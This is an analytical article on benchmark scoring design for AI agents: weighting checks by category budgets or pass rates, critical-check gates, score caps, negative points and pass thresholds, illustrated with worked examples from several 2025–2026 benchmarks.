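Long trees are also expensive to grade, because the judge considers each leaf separately. Grading a submission cost about $66 in 2025. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), which still uses the full set of 20 papers, reports a cost of about $832 for one complete evaluation with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Starace and colleagues tried merging everything below the third level, so that the judge gave a whole branch one score between 0 and 1. On one submission, this cut the cost tenfold and gave nearly the same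 total score, but results were unsatisfactory in other cases, so the method isn't ready to replace grading each leaf.

### A fixed budget for each category

A benchmark can get much of the benefit of a tree with only two levels. MBABench-2.0, by Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, sets 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet. It has 129 checks in 12 categories, and each category has a fixed share of the score. Some of the categories show how much this changes:

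| Category | Checks | Share if all checks counted equally | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Formulas | 10 | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| Error checks | 14 | 10.9% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 27 | 20.9% | 14.0% |
| Formatting | 36 | 27.9% | 9.5% |

Without the budgets, formatting would count twelve times as much as accuracy. The budgets make accuracy count twice as much as formatting, and adding a 37th formatting check would only split formatting's 9.5% into smaller shares.

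Within a category, a check's share depends on how important it is. Poeltl and colleagues use four levels, with base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. They multiply the base weight by 0.35 for nine checks that an agent can largely pass by keeping or restating what the input workbook already contains. The formula is

weight of a check = (base weight × discount) / (sum of the same product over the category) × category budget

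where the discount is 0.35 for those nine checks and 1 for the rest. The category for assumptions has a budget of 7% and seven checks, whose discounted weights add up to 11.90. One of them asks for a single date cell that drives the whole timeline. It has a base weight of 5 and no discount, so it is worth 5/11.90 × 7%, or 2.94% of the score. Another check in the category has the same base weight but does get the discount, and is worth 1.03%.

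Some checks don't apply to every task. If a small workbook has no key inputs worth naming, the check for named inputs drops out, the sum falls to 10.90 and the date check rises to 3.21%, but the category still has 7%. The balance between categories therefore stays the same across tasks, although the number of checks varies from 105 to 126.

When all of the checks apply, their weights range from 0.08% for saving the file in the right format to 10.36% for getting the final calculations right. Finance experts chose all the inputs to the formula that calculates these weights, including the base weights, the 0.35 discount, the category budgets, and each check's category and level. Because these choices interact, a discounted "important" check in the assumptions category is worth 0.41%, less than the 0.59% for a check the experts labeled "not absolutely crucial".

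The 10.36% weight on the final calculations is the more serious problem, because a workbook can get them wrong and still score 89.6% by passing every other check. Poeltl and colleagues warn that the score can be deceptively high, and estimate that even the unchanged input workbook would get around 50%. The budgets keep formatting from outweighing accuracy, but they don't make correct calculations mandatory. The headline figure is instead a pass rate, which requires correct final calculations and allows only a few violations at each level of importance. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

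### The choices that remain at each branch

Even when every group of checks has the same weight, the way the checks are grouped affects how much each part of the task counts. A KNOWS task on the history of video games has six checks on the title slide, eight on the content slides, four on the summary slide and four on the pictures in the content slides. The content slides therefore supply two of the four groups and half of the average checkpoint fraction. Putting the picture checks in with the other content checks would leave three groups and reduce the content slides' share to a third, even though all 22 checks would stay the same.

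Nesting also doesn't remove duplication when the related checks sit in different branches. PaperBench has separate leaves for writing an experiment's code, running it and matching its results, so an agent that never writes the code fails all three kinds of leaf. Starace and colleagues order their leaves so that later ones depend on earlier ones, but the trees don't record exactly which leaves depend on which. They suggest dependency graphs as a possible improvement. FDE-Bench's dependencies are explicit in its formula, so a reader can see that a failed build reduces the whole score to zero and decide whether that is reasonable.

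The most consequential judgment in PaperBench is how much to credit code that produces no results. Starace and colleagues note that matching the results would be enough in principle, because that is what reproducing a paper means. They included the other leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. The scores for each kind of leaf show how much this matters:

| Model | Writing code | Running it | Matching results | Overall |
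|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 21.0% |
| o1 | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0% | 13.2% |

Nearly all of Sonnet's 21 points must come from code, which implies that code has somewhat more than half of the total weight. The same runs would score about 12.6% if each kind of leaf had a third of the weight, and 0.7% if only the results counted. Sonnet had mostly written code that didn't run successfully, so the 21% doesn't mean that it could reproduce a fifth of a typical paper.

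The order of the two models depends much less on the weights. Leaving the results aside, o1 would overtake Sonnet only if running the code had more than about 80% of the weight. Few people would choose that, so the exact weights would matter little for choosing between these two models, but a great deal for judging how close either was to reproducing research.

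## InfraBench: weights taken from how often checks are failed

A benchmark can also calculate its weights from test results instead of asking experts to choose them. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most points to the checks that agents fail most often. In each of its 12 tasks, an agent sets up or repairs computer infrastructure, such as a database cluster whose machines have lost contact with one another. The agent has administrator rights, a time limit of typically 30 minutes and no access to the grading scripts. Gao and colleagues ran 18 configurations three times on every task, for a total of 54 attempts per task and 648 overall.

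### The rule

Let p be the share of recorded attempts that pass a check. Then

weight of the check = (1 − p) + 0.1 = 1.1 − p

Each check's weight is the share of attempts that fail it, plus 0.1. A check that every attempt passes therefore gets a weight of 0.1, one that half of them pass gets 0.6, and one that none pass gets 1.1. The added 0.1 means that routine work still earns some credit. Attempts are then scored with the usual weighted score. The rule applies to ten of the twelve tasks, because the graders for the other two give only a pass or a fail.

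Gao and colleagues give the example of an attempt that passes seven of eight checks and fails the hardest. It would score 0.875 with equal weights, but scores about 0.53 under their rule. A score of about 0.53 would result if, for example, 92% of attempts passed each of the seven easier checks and none passed the eighth. The seven would then weigh 0.18 each, 1.26 in total, and the eighth would weigh 1.1, so the score would be 1.26/2.36.

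A task on repairing Ceph, a distributed storage system, seems to work this way. It has eight checks, and 16 of the 18 configurations average 0.54, 0.69, 0.85 or 1.00 on it. Missing the same check in three, two, one or none of the three attempts would produce those averages. The check is probably the one for a hidden setting that slows down recovery, which 15 configurations left in place at least once.

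The rule moves points only within a task. Each task still counts for a twelfth of the final mean, even if every configuration solves it on every attempt. The rule is also fairly mild. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a method that weights whole questions by 1/p, where p is the share of attempts that solve the question, so a question solved in 2% of attempts counts 50 times as much as one solved in all of them. In InfraBench, the largest possible ratio between the weights of two checks is 11.

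### The incident marker

The Pelican task is the most extreme example of the rule. Pelican is software for sharing scientific data between institutions, and the task recreates a real incident at a university computing center. After staff rebuilt a server, its new identity didn't match the registry that authorizes it, and users couldn't get any data. The agent has to restore trust between the server and the registry, get the dependent services working, and clear a marker used to show operators that the incident is still open.

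The strongest attempts usually pass 14 of the 15 checks and leave the marker behind. Only one attempt in 54 cleared it, a run by Grok 4.5, so the check weighs 1.1 − 1/54, or about 1.08. Equal weights would give these near misses 0.93. Under the rule, 11 of the 18 configurations average 0.50. (Some of the other 14 checks must be unscored, since 14 weights of at least 0.1 would bring the score to 0.56 or more. Gao and colleagues leave purely informational checks out of the score.)

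Gao and colleagues have a reason to care about the marker, since operators who see it will think the outage is continuing. But half the task's credit is a lot for clearing it. An agent that cleared the marker and repaired nothing would score about the same as one that got the data flowing again and forgot the marker. Most people running a data service would readily choose the second agent, though no attempt actually cleared the marker without repairing anything.

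The check also does little to separate the agents. Claude Fable 5, which leads the benchmark, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which comes last, both average 0.50 on Pelican. Gao and colleagues give easy checks a low weight because they carry little signal about which agent is better, but a check that nearly every agent fails carries just as little. The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so results vary most when about half the attempts pass. The marker check therefore has a tiny effective weight, even though its written weight is the largest on its task.

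### Mean score and perfect completion

Gao and colleagues report the share of attempts that pass everything beside the mean score. The top six configurations by mean score are:

| Model | Mean score | Perfect attempts | Attempts scoring at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 84.3% | 75.0% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.1% | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 81.4% | 69.4% | 77.8% |
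| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.2% | 63.9% | 86.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.3% | 66.7% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.8 has a higher mean score than Kimi K3 but one fewer perfect attempt (23 of 36, against 24). Its lead on the mean comes from one task, setting up a Ceph cluster from scratch, where it scores 1.00 and Kimi K3 scores 0.11. That gap adds 7.4 points to Opus 4.8's lead in the overall mean, and Kimi K3 makes up more than half of that on the other tasks. The means have standard errors of 7.5 and 8.4 points, so neither ranking is strong evidence that one model is better.

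Gao and colleagues say that their weights widen the separation between configurations, but they don't publish the ranking under equal weights, so the effect on the order is unknown. Of the 648 attempts, 374 were perfect and would score 1 under any weights, so the number of perfect attempts for each configuration doesn't depend on the weights. The top four configurations rank in the same order by perfect attempts as by mean score. Further down, where neighbors are often a point or two apart, equal weights could well change the order.

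### Repairs, restarts and leftovers

Gao and colleagues also sort the checks by what they test:

| Kind of check | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Functional: the repair works now | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: it survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: nothing stale is left behind | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

InfraBench concludes that agents behave as if the task ends when the fault disappears. That may be right, but all the cleanup checks come from two tasks. The Pelican task accounts for 54 of the 486 verdicts, and the other 432 come from a task on Slurm, a program that assigns jobs to machines in a cluster. The functional rate may also make agents look too good, because the list of sorted checks seems to include none from either Ceph task or from a hard database-recovery task.

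The Slurm task requires removing the same leftover configuration files from three machines, with one check for each machine. No tested configuration passed these checks. The highest average score, reached by eight configurations, is 0.49, which suggests that the three checks carry about half the points. This is the duplication problem again, since one omission counts three times. The weighting rule makes it worse by giving each of the three checks a weight at or near the maximum.

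The marker and the leftover files account for most of the points that the leader, Fable 5, loses. It falls 10.8 points short of a perfect mean, and about 8.4 of those come from Pelican and Slurm. Gao and colleagues write that obligations remaining after the repair are "where most of the score is lost". This is partly because their rule gives the most points to the checks that agents fail most often.

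### Changing the pool

Because the weights come from pass rates, an agent's score depends on which other agents were tested. Suppose agents A and B from the earlier example are the only ones tested. A always misses only the fifth check, and B passes all five in 60% of its runs and none in the rest. Across both agents, 80% of runs pass each of the first four checks and 30% pass the fifth. The weights are 0.3 for each of the first four and 0.8 for the fifth, so A scores 1.2/2.0, or 0.60, the same as B.

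| Agents tested | Weight of each of checks 1–4 | Weight of check 5 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, a copy of A, and B | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| A, B, and a copy of B | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| A, B, and an agent that fails everything | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

B's score stays at 0.60 because its runs are again all-or-nothing. Adding a copy of A gives no new information about either agent, but it puts B ahead because agents now fail the fifth check more often, so that check weighs more. Adding a copy of B has the opposite effect. The useless agent in the last row also helps A by bringing the weights closer to equal.

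A larger pool reduces this effect. With 18 configurations, adding or removing one changes a weight by at most about 0.06. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated the difficulty of benchmark questions from 12 models and found that the estimates stayed stable when any one model was left out. But models from one company may share weaknesses, and half of InfraBench's configurations use models from Anthropic or Google. If all five Anthropic models always failed a check that the other 13 configurations always passed, the check's weight would be 0.38, compared with 0.17 if the pool had only one Anthropic model.

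Small changes in a check's weight can still matter near a threshold. The near misses on Pelican barely reach 0.5, while those on Slurm score 0.49. If Grok 4.5's one complete attempt had also left the marker, the marker check would weigh 1.10 instead of 1.08, and the Pelican near misses would most likely drop below 0.5. This change in Grok 4.5's result would then lower Fable 5's share of attempts scoring at least 0.5 from 91.7% to 83.3%.

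*RankLLM* (2026), another method of ranking models, builds this dependence into its definition of difficulty. It rates questions as harder when competent models fail them, and models as more competent when they solve hard questions. Under such a scheme, a failure by Fable 5 could count for more than one by DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the result would still depend on which models were in the pool.

### What freezing the weights fixes

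Gao and colleagues calculated the weights once, from all the attempts in their paper, and then froze them. They ship the weights with the tasks and promise to announce any later recalculation as a new version. A published score therefore does not change when new configurations join the leaderboard, and nobody can lower a rival configuration's score by submitting several copies of it. Anyone with the files can also recompute a score.

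Freezing the weights doesn't remove the influence of the original pool. If Gao and colleagues had frozen them after testing A, a copy of A, and B, then B would stay ahead of A for as long as those weights were used. The weights can also go out of date. Once agents routinely clear the incident marker, that check will be easy but still worth half the Pelican task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are "population-dependent by construction".

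*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) has a similar problem because it keeps only the questions that at least one of seven chosen models got wrong. It calls the resulting range of scores "a statement about that pool on that date", a description that also fits InfraBench's weights.

Another problem is that the first 18 configurations helped set the weights used to score them, while later entrants did not. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance questions, avoids this when it reports results by difficulty, because it rates each question's difficulty using only the 16 models other than the one being scored. In the example of A and B, this method would score A on weights taken from B alone. Those weights are all equal, so A would get 0.80, ahead of B's 0.60. But each agent would then be scored on different weights, which makes the comparison harder to defend.

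### Rarity and importance

The case for the rule is strongest where the checks agents fail are also the ones that matter, as in the database-recovery task. The missing data is in a log file, and an agent that opens the database before copying the log can cause the software to discard that data. Thirteen of the 18 configurations score below 0.65. Losing a customer's data is serious enough that an agent should not be able to make up for it by passing routine checks.

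Other checks are rarely passed because they are obscure, like the one for the hidden Ceph setting, or perhaps because nobody told the agent about them. Gao and colleagues describe the leftovers in one place as residue that "the task asks them to remove" and in another as part of "an implicit obligation". The difference matters because ignoring an instruction is a worse fault than failing to guess a preference. InfraBench's task packages on Hugging Face cover five of the 12 tasks and include neither Pelican nor Slurm, so they don't show which description is right.

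A check can also be important and easy. The purpose of the Pelican repair is to let users retrieve data, but the check for this shares half the score with all the others because most agents pass it. An expert setting the weights by hand would presumably have given it the largest one.

In the worst case, a check is faulty and rejects correct work, so no attempt passes it and the rule gives it the maximum weight of 1.1. Grok 4.5 passed the Pelican marker check, so that check is at least possible to pass. The pass rates don't show whether the same is true of the leftover-files check on Slurm.

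Running a known correct solution would help to rule this out. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 repair tasks, requires that a reference solution pass each task and that doing nothing fail it. Its comparison of benchmarks marks InfraBench as having no such test, though the same mark can also mean "not stated". Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, also looks for tasks that leading agents mostly fail, but it puts them through an automated audit and a human one before accepting them into its index. InfraBench could likewise use its pass rates to find the checks that most need a second look, and let people who run such systems set the weights.

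## Mind2Web 2, PPT-Eval and MA-Bench: critical checks, score caps and negative points

Even when people who know the work choose sensible weights, enough minor passes can outweigh a fatal error in a plain weighted sum, like the wrong final calculations in MBABench-2.0. To keep every run with a fatal error below 0.5, the check for that error needs more than half of the total weight. Two checks can't both have that much, so a task with two ways to fail completely, such as losing a customer's data and publishing a password, needs a scoring rule other than a plain weighted sum.

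### Mind2Web 2: critical checks as a gate

Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind2Web 2*, set 130 tasks that require long searches of the live web. Each task has a tree of checks, with 34 yes/no checks on average, and a judge decides them. Every check, and every group of checks, is either critical or non-critical. The score of a group depends on the checks and smaller groups directly beneath it:

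- If any critical one scores below 1, the group scores 0.
- If all the critical ones score 1, the group scores the average of the non-critical ones.
- If there are only critical ones and all score 1, the group scores 1.

One task asks for five pieces of white IKEA furniture within a budget. The budget check is critical. The five pieces are non-critical groups, so the agent can earn partial credit for each. Within a piece, every check is critical. Here is an invented answer whose total price fits the budget:

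| Piece | From IKEA | White | Price correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed frame | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Wardrobe | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Desk | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Chair | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |
| Shelf | No | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The budget check passes, so the task's score is the average of the five pieces' scores, 2/5 or 0.40. Counting all 16 checks equally would give 13/16, or 0.81. If the same three faults were all in the desk, the other four pieces would be right and the task would score 0.80. The higher score suits a shopper, who could buy the four good pieces and look for another desk.

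Suppose all five pieces are right but the total is over budget. With equal weights the score would be 15/16, or 0.94, but because the budget check is critical, the score is 0. Passing this check adds no points, since only the non-critical groups count toward the score. A zero is severe if the total is one dollar too high and the shopper could swap the chair for a cheaper one.

The published results cover 120 of the tasks, except that people attempted only 30:

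| System | Average partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.54 | 28% |
| Grok DeeperSearch | 0.52 | 27% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.45 | 18% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.42 | 15% |
| Grok DeepSearch | 0.40 | 18% |
| People | 0.79 | 54% |

Perplexity Deep Research and Grok DeepSearch swap ranks between the two columns, but the gaps are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. All these systems date from 2025, so the scores don't show how current agents perform. Long web tasks were still hard in Xu, Chen and colleagues' newer benchmark, *CAP* (2026), where the best of eight browser agents completed 8.0% of tasks that span several websites. The two success rates aren't comparable because the benchmarks use different tasks.

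A critical check also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Gou and colleagues found only seven real errors in a sample of 720 verdicts, or about 1%. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 28% of answers graded on a tree with 34 checks would contain at least one wrong verdict. With equal weights, one wrong verdict would change the score by about 0.03, but wrongly failing a critical check at the top of the tree would reduce the whole score to zero.

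### Errors that void later steps

Some groups in Mind2Web 2 are also sequential, so a failed check voids the ones after it. If a task asks for a particular paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the email. *WebArena-Pro* applies the same idea to its partial scores by listing each check's prerequisites. A check counts as failed if a prerequisite fails, and the score is the share of checks that count as passed.

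Take five checks, each a prerequisite for the next. An agent that fails only the second scores 0.2 under this rule and 0.8 without it. One that fails only the fifth scores 0.8 either way. If the first failure in a chain of n checks is at check k, then

score with a cascade = (k − 1) / n

An early check therefore has a much larger effect than its equal weight suggests. The earlier example of ten checks, each passed 90% of the time with independent failures, gave an average of 0.90 and a strict pass rate of about 35%. Chaining the checks, so that each earns points only if all the earlier ones passed, lowers the average to about 0.59. The strict pass rate doesn't change, because a run that fails any check already fails under strict scoring.

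The email address of the wrong author is useless, so the cascade is clearly right in that case. It is harder to defend when an agent filters a table wrongly but then charts the result correctly. Someone who corrects the filter will get a correct chart with no further work, so the second step had value.

### PPT-Eval: credit for part of what is critical

*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) uses Mind2Web 2's trees for 120 PowerPoint tasks but rejects its gate because it often gave no credit for real progress. In one task, the agent had to add a fourth virtual processor, vCPU4, to a diagram. It added the circle for vCPU4, but its work scores 0 under the gate because it put the circle in the wrong place and didn't update a related timing diagram.

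Their replacement averages the critical checks and then deducts for failures on the others. Let C be the average score of the critical checks or groups, and N the average of the non-critical ones. Then

score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

If a group has only one kind, its score is the plain average. The 0.3 is the most that non-critical failures can cost.

Another task asks for a text box explaining "prostomium", the lobe above an earthworm's mouth, placed over that word on a diagram. The agent wrote a good explanation on the right slide but put the box near the bottom. The position check is critical. Gandhi and colleagues report a score of 0.67, which is what the formula gives for passing two of three critical checks with no deductions:

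| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web 2 | A critical check failed | 0 |
| PPT-Eval | 2/3 − 0.3 × (1 − 1) | 0.67 |

If half of the non-critical checks had failed as well, the new rule would give 0.52. Some credit seems right, since the user only has to drag the box up the slide.

The disagreement comes partly from what counts as critical in each benchmark. In Mind2Web 2, a critical check is often a constraint, and the work that earns points falls under the non-critical groups. In PPT-Eval, the critical checks cover the main work, and the non-critical ones cover matters such as style and unnecessary changes. The old formula would therefore give 0 to a slide that met every core requirement but failed all the style checks. The new formula would work just as badly on the furniture task, where an answer that kept to the budget but failed every other check would score 0.70.

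PPT-Eval's rule also keeps part of the original flaw. Passing the minor checks can't raise a score above C, so good formatting can't make up for a missing diagram. Passing other critical checks can still make up for a fatal error, though, and a run that fails one of ten critical checks can score 0.90. That score is fine if the error is a misplaced text box, but much less so if it is the wrong discount rate in a financial model.

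Does the new rule fit human judgment better? Gandhi and colleagues had people make attempts at 30 tasks with intended levels of completion, then compared those levels with the scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.77. The match was good at both ends and weaker between them:

| Intended level | Scores in the expected range |
|---|---|
| No progress | 100% |
| Some progress, below 0.5 | 44% |
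| Significant progress, 0.5 or more | 62% |
| Perfect completion | 89% |

The paper doesn't report the same figures for the old rule, so the new rule's figures aren't evidence that it is better. Both rules give 0 for no progress on the critical checks and 1 for passing everything. They differ only on unfinished work, where the new rule matched people least well. Annotators compared the two rules on each task and voted for the better one, but the paper doesn't give the vote counts. The new rule probably fits better, because the old one would have given many of the unfinished attempts 0, but the size of the improvement is unknown.

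Using the new rule instead of the gate can't change which model completes the most tasks. It can raise a model's average score but not lower it, because no run scores less than it would under the gate. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% of the tasks and averaged 0.57 under the new rule. Under the gate, its average would have been between 0.45 and 0.57.

### UniClawBench: a ceiling on the score

A score cap allows partial credit for a seriously flawed run while keeping it well short of a pass. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *UniClawBench*, use caps in 400 everyday computer tasks. The judge first adds up the weighted checks and then applies any caps:

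score = the smaller of the weighted score and the lowest cap that applies

One task asks the agent to find five images from the Library of Congress with clear rights statements. Its checks cover correctness (30%), evidence (25%), breadth of search (20%), avoiding named traps (15%) and clarity (10%). These are some of its caps:

| Fault | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Ignores the restriction on sources | 0.30 |
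| Simply takes the first five search results | 0.40 |
| Treats thumbnails as proof of full images | 0.55 |
| Leaves the rights unclear | 0.70 |
| Omits only minor files or logs | 0.85 |

The task's pass threshold is 0.90, so any of these faults rules out a pass.

When two agents both relied on thumbnails, the cap lowers the one whose checks add up to 0.95 to 0.55 but leaves the one whose checks add up to 0.50 unchanged, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.45 to 0.05. A second fault with a higher cap doesn't lower the score further, except through any ordinary checks it fails.

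Whether a cap applies also depends on how the judge interprets a fault. In a published run of the image task, the agent fetched one page of 25 results and accepted suitable images in order until it had five. The judge wrote that this appeared to break the instruction not to take the first five results, but still scored the attempt 0.65. That score is defensible because the agent tested each image and rejected at least one, so its choices weren't "simply" the first five. A stricter judge could have applied the cap and lowered the score to 0.40. After a simulated user asked for corrections, the agent rebuilt its results and scored 0.96.

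Chen and colleagues also asked three experts to grade 50 runs. The judge's pass/fail verdict matched the experts' majority verdict on 92% of the runs, and its scores correlated at 0.71 with the experts' average. The agreement on verdicts is more reassuring than the agreement on exact scores, though the study didn't test the caps separately.

### MA-Bench: points below zero

Critical checks and caps limit what a bad run can earn, while negative points subtract from the score for each mistake. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses negative points to grade military planning. A model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words setting out the problem planners must solve. Across ten scenarios, experts wrote 1,100 checks for things a brief should contain and 157 for specific mistakes, such as treating a moderate-confidence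 claim about who was behind an attack as confirmed fact.

| Severity | Weight | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | 484 |
| Important | +5 | 536 |
| Slightly important | +2 | 80 |
| Detrimental | −5 | 82 |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 75 |

The score charges mistakes in the same units as omissions:

score = (weights of the requirements met − penalties for the wrong moves made) / total weight of the requirements

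Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues work through a case with three requirements, worth 9, 5 and 2 points, and one wrong move worth −9. The requirements add up to 16:

| Brief | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the first two, avoids the mistake | 14/16 | 0.875 |
| Meets all three, makes the mistake | (16 − 9)/16 | 0.44 |
| Meets none, makes the mistake | −9/16 | −0.56 |

MA-Bench does not floor scores at zero, because a floor would hide the mistakes that the penalties are meant to expose. The last brief would then get the same score as a blank page, although a commander who acted on it could be much worse off. If a report needs a scale from 0 to 100, MA-Bench converts the scores only at that stage and keeps the originals.

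The penalties are small in practice. MA-Bench defines a critically detrimental move as one that "partial credit must not offset", but under its formula a single critically important requirement offsets it exactly. An average scenario has about 720 points of requirements, so one such move lowers the score by about 0.013. Making every wrong move in the benchmark would lower the score by only about 0.15. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore also publish the number of wrong moves, which is a better warning for a commander than the score.

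Even small penalties can change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Kimi K3 meets 50.7% of the requirements and GPT-6 Astra 48.9%, but Kimi K3 makes 5.0 wrong moves per brief and Astra 3.1. On an average scenario, the penalties lower Kimi K3's score by about 0.05 and Astra's by about 0.03. Astra finishes ahead, 0.485 to 0.481, but would probably be behind without the penalties. The confidence intervals extend about 0.08 either way, so the order isn't reliable with or without the penalties.

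The judge is also least reliable on the checks that subtract points. On 22 verdicts about critically detrimental moves, it agreed with the majority of four experts only 64% of the time, compared with 78% over all checks. In those verdicts, it reported a mistake about five times as often as the experts did. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected confusing wording in some of these checks before the main test, so the gap between the judge and the experts may be smaller there. If it isn't, many briefs lost points for mistakes they didn't make.

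### How sure an agent should be

Penalties change whether an agent should include something it doubts. Suppose a statement earns w points if it is right and loses v if it is wrong, and leaving it out earns nothing. If p is the chance that it is right, the expected gain from including it is

p × w − (1 − p) × v

This is positive when

p > v / (v + w)

Without a penalty, v is 0 and every guess is worth including. With MA-Bench's weights, the agent needs at least this much confidence:

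| Points if right | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 64% |
| 2 | 71% | 82% |

The ratio of penalty to gain therefore sets how sure an agent should be before it makes a statement. A benchmark designer who thinks a false statement does three times as much harm as a true one does good should set v = 3w, and the agent should then include a statement only when it is more than 75% sure that the statement is true.

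A floor at zero on the total score would make agents more willing to guess. Consider a brief that has earned 2 points and could add a statement worth 5 points if right and −9 if wrong. Without a floor, the agent needs to be more than 64% sure to gain on average by adding it. With a floor, it can lose only the 2 points it has, so the break-even falls to 2/7, or 29%. An agent with no points has nothing to lose, so it should add any statement that might be right.

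MA-Bench discourages guessing less than it appears to from the table, because a wrong statement loses points only if it matches one of the listed wrong moves. If one in ten wrong statements does, a 9-point penalty averages only 0.9 points per wrong statement, and a 5-point guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15% chance of being right. The word limit discourages some guessing, since a doubtful sentence takes space from a better one. Without the limit, scores followed length closely, with a rank correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.26 under it. An agent can often also avoid the penalty for presenting a guess as fact by stating the claim with its uncertainty.

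The models don't seem to avoid mistakes more when the penalty is larger. They made the flagged mistake on 25.9% of the detrimental checks and 28.3% of the critically detrimental ones. This isn't surprising, because the models don't see the checks. The penalties can change how cautiously models act only if someone tells the models about them or trains the models on scores that include them.

The same formula works for critical checks and caps, which are penalties that grow with what an agent has already earned. Let s be the score that the agent would get if it left the doubtful statement out. If a wrong statement fails a critical check at the top of the tree, the agent loses all of s, so v = s. If it triggers a cap of c, the agent loses s − c, or nothing if s is already below the cap. Here is the confidence needed to include a statement worth 0.10:

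| If the statement is wrong | Agent with 0.80 | Agent with 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Any | Any |
| Fixed penalty of 0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| Cap of 0.55 | 71% | Any |
| Critical check fails | 89% | 75% |

The rules also differ in what can make up for a serious error:

| Rule | What can make up for the error |
|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | Any other passed checks |
| Critical check at the top of the tree | Nothing |
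| Cascade | Checks that don't depend on the failed one |
| PPT-Eval's formula | Other critical checks |
| Score cap | Other checks, but only up to the cap |
| Negative points | Any other requirements met |

A critical check is best kept for harm that an agent can reliably avoid by taking care, such as deleting a customer's files. It works poorly for uncertain judgments, because an agent with a score of 0.80 would have to leave out a useful finding that it was 85% sure of. A fixed penalty suits those judgments better, because the designer can set it to match the harm of a wrong answer. PPT-Eval's formula suits work that a person will review and finish, where a serious fault is visible and easy to fix.

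## EverydayBench: where to set the pass threshold

UniClawBench caps a run's score at 0.85 if it omits minor files, which rules out a pass only because the pass threshold is 0.90. With a threshold of 0.80, the same run could pass. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They ran 23 configurations once on each of 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a bag under $75 for a full day's backpacking.

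Tasks have 4.3 components on average. A judge grades each component from 1, for missing or largely unsatisfactory work, to 5, for work that fully meets the request. The overall score is the weighted average of the grades, divided by 5. An output that violates the required format scores 0.

A run passes a task if it scores at least 0.85 and no component is graded below 3. A run with a 4 on every component scores 0.80 and fails. A run with only 4s and 5s passes if the components graded 5 carry at least a quarter of the weight.

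### From 0.75 to 0.95

Huang and colleagues recalculated the pass rates of the 19 configurations on their main leaderboard at five thresholds. They compared each ranking with the one at 0.85 and with the ranking by mean score, which needs no threshold. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical.

| Threshold | Runs that pass | Correlation with the 0.85 ranking | Correlation with the mean-score ranking |
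|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 53.86% | 0.974 | 0.916 |
| 0.80 | 44.09% | 0.979 | 0.909 |
| 0.85 | 31.72% | 1 | 0.902 |
| 0.90 | 18.39% | 0.942 | 0.823 |
| 0.95 | 7.38% | 0.868 | 0.753 |

The pass rate falls by about two thirds as the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.90, so an agent's pass rate means little unless the threshold is stated beside it. The ranking changes much less, and Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1 is first or tied for first at every threshold. At 0.95, though, only 108 of 1,463 runs pass, an average of fewer than six per configuration, so one or two verdicts can move a configuration several places.

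A high correlation over 19 configurations can still hide a reversal that matters to a buyer. Huang and colleagues also ran GPT-6 Sol in the Codex agent software at several levels of reasoning effort. Here is how many of the 77 tasks it passed at two of them:

| Threshold | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 55 | 48 |
| 0.80 | 43 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 5 |

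At 0.75, medium effort is ahead by seven tasks, and it is faster too. At 0.85 it is behind by eight. Someone who is happy to tidy up a decent draft would have a reason to choose medium effort, while someone who wants to use the result as it comes would choose high. (With one run per task, some of the difference may be luck.)

The reversal comes from the runs between the two thresholds. When a threshold rises from s to t, each agent loses the runs that cleared s but don't clear t, so

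change in A's lead = share of B's runs lost − share of A's runs lost

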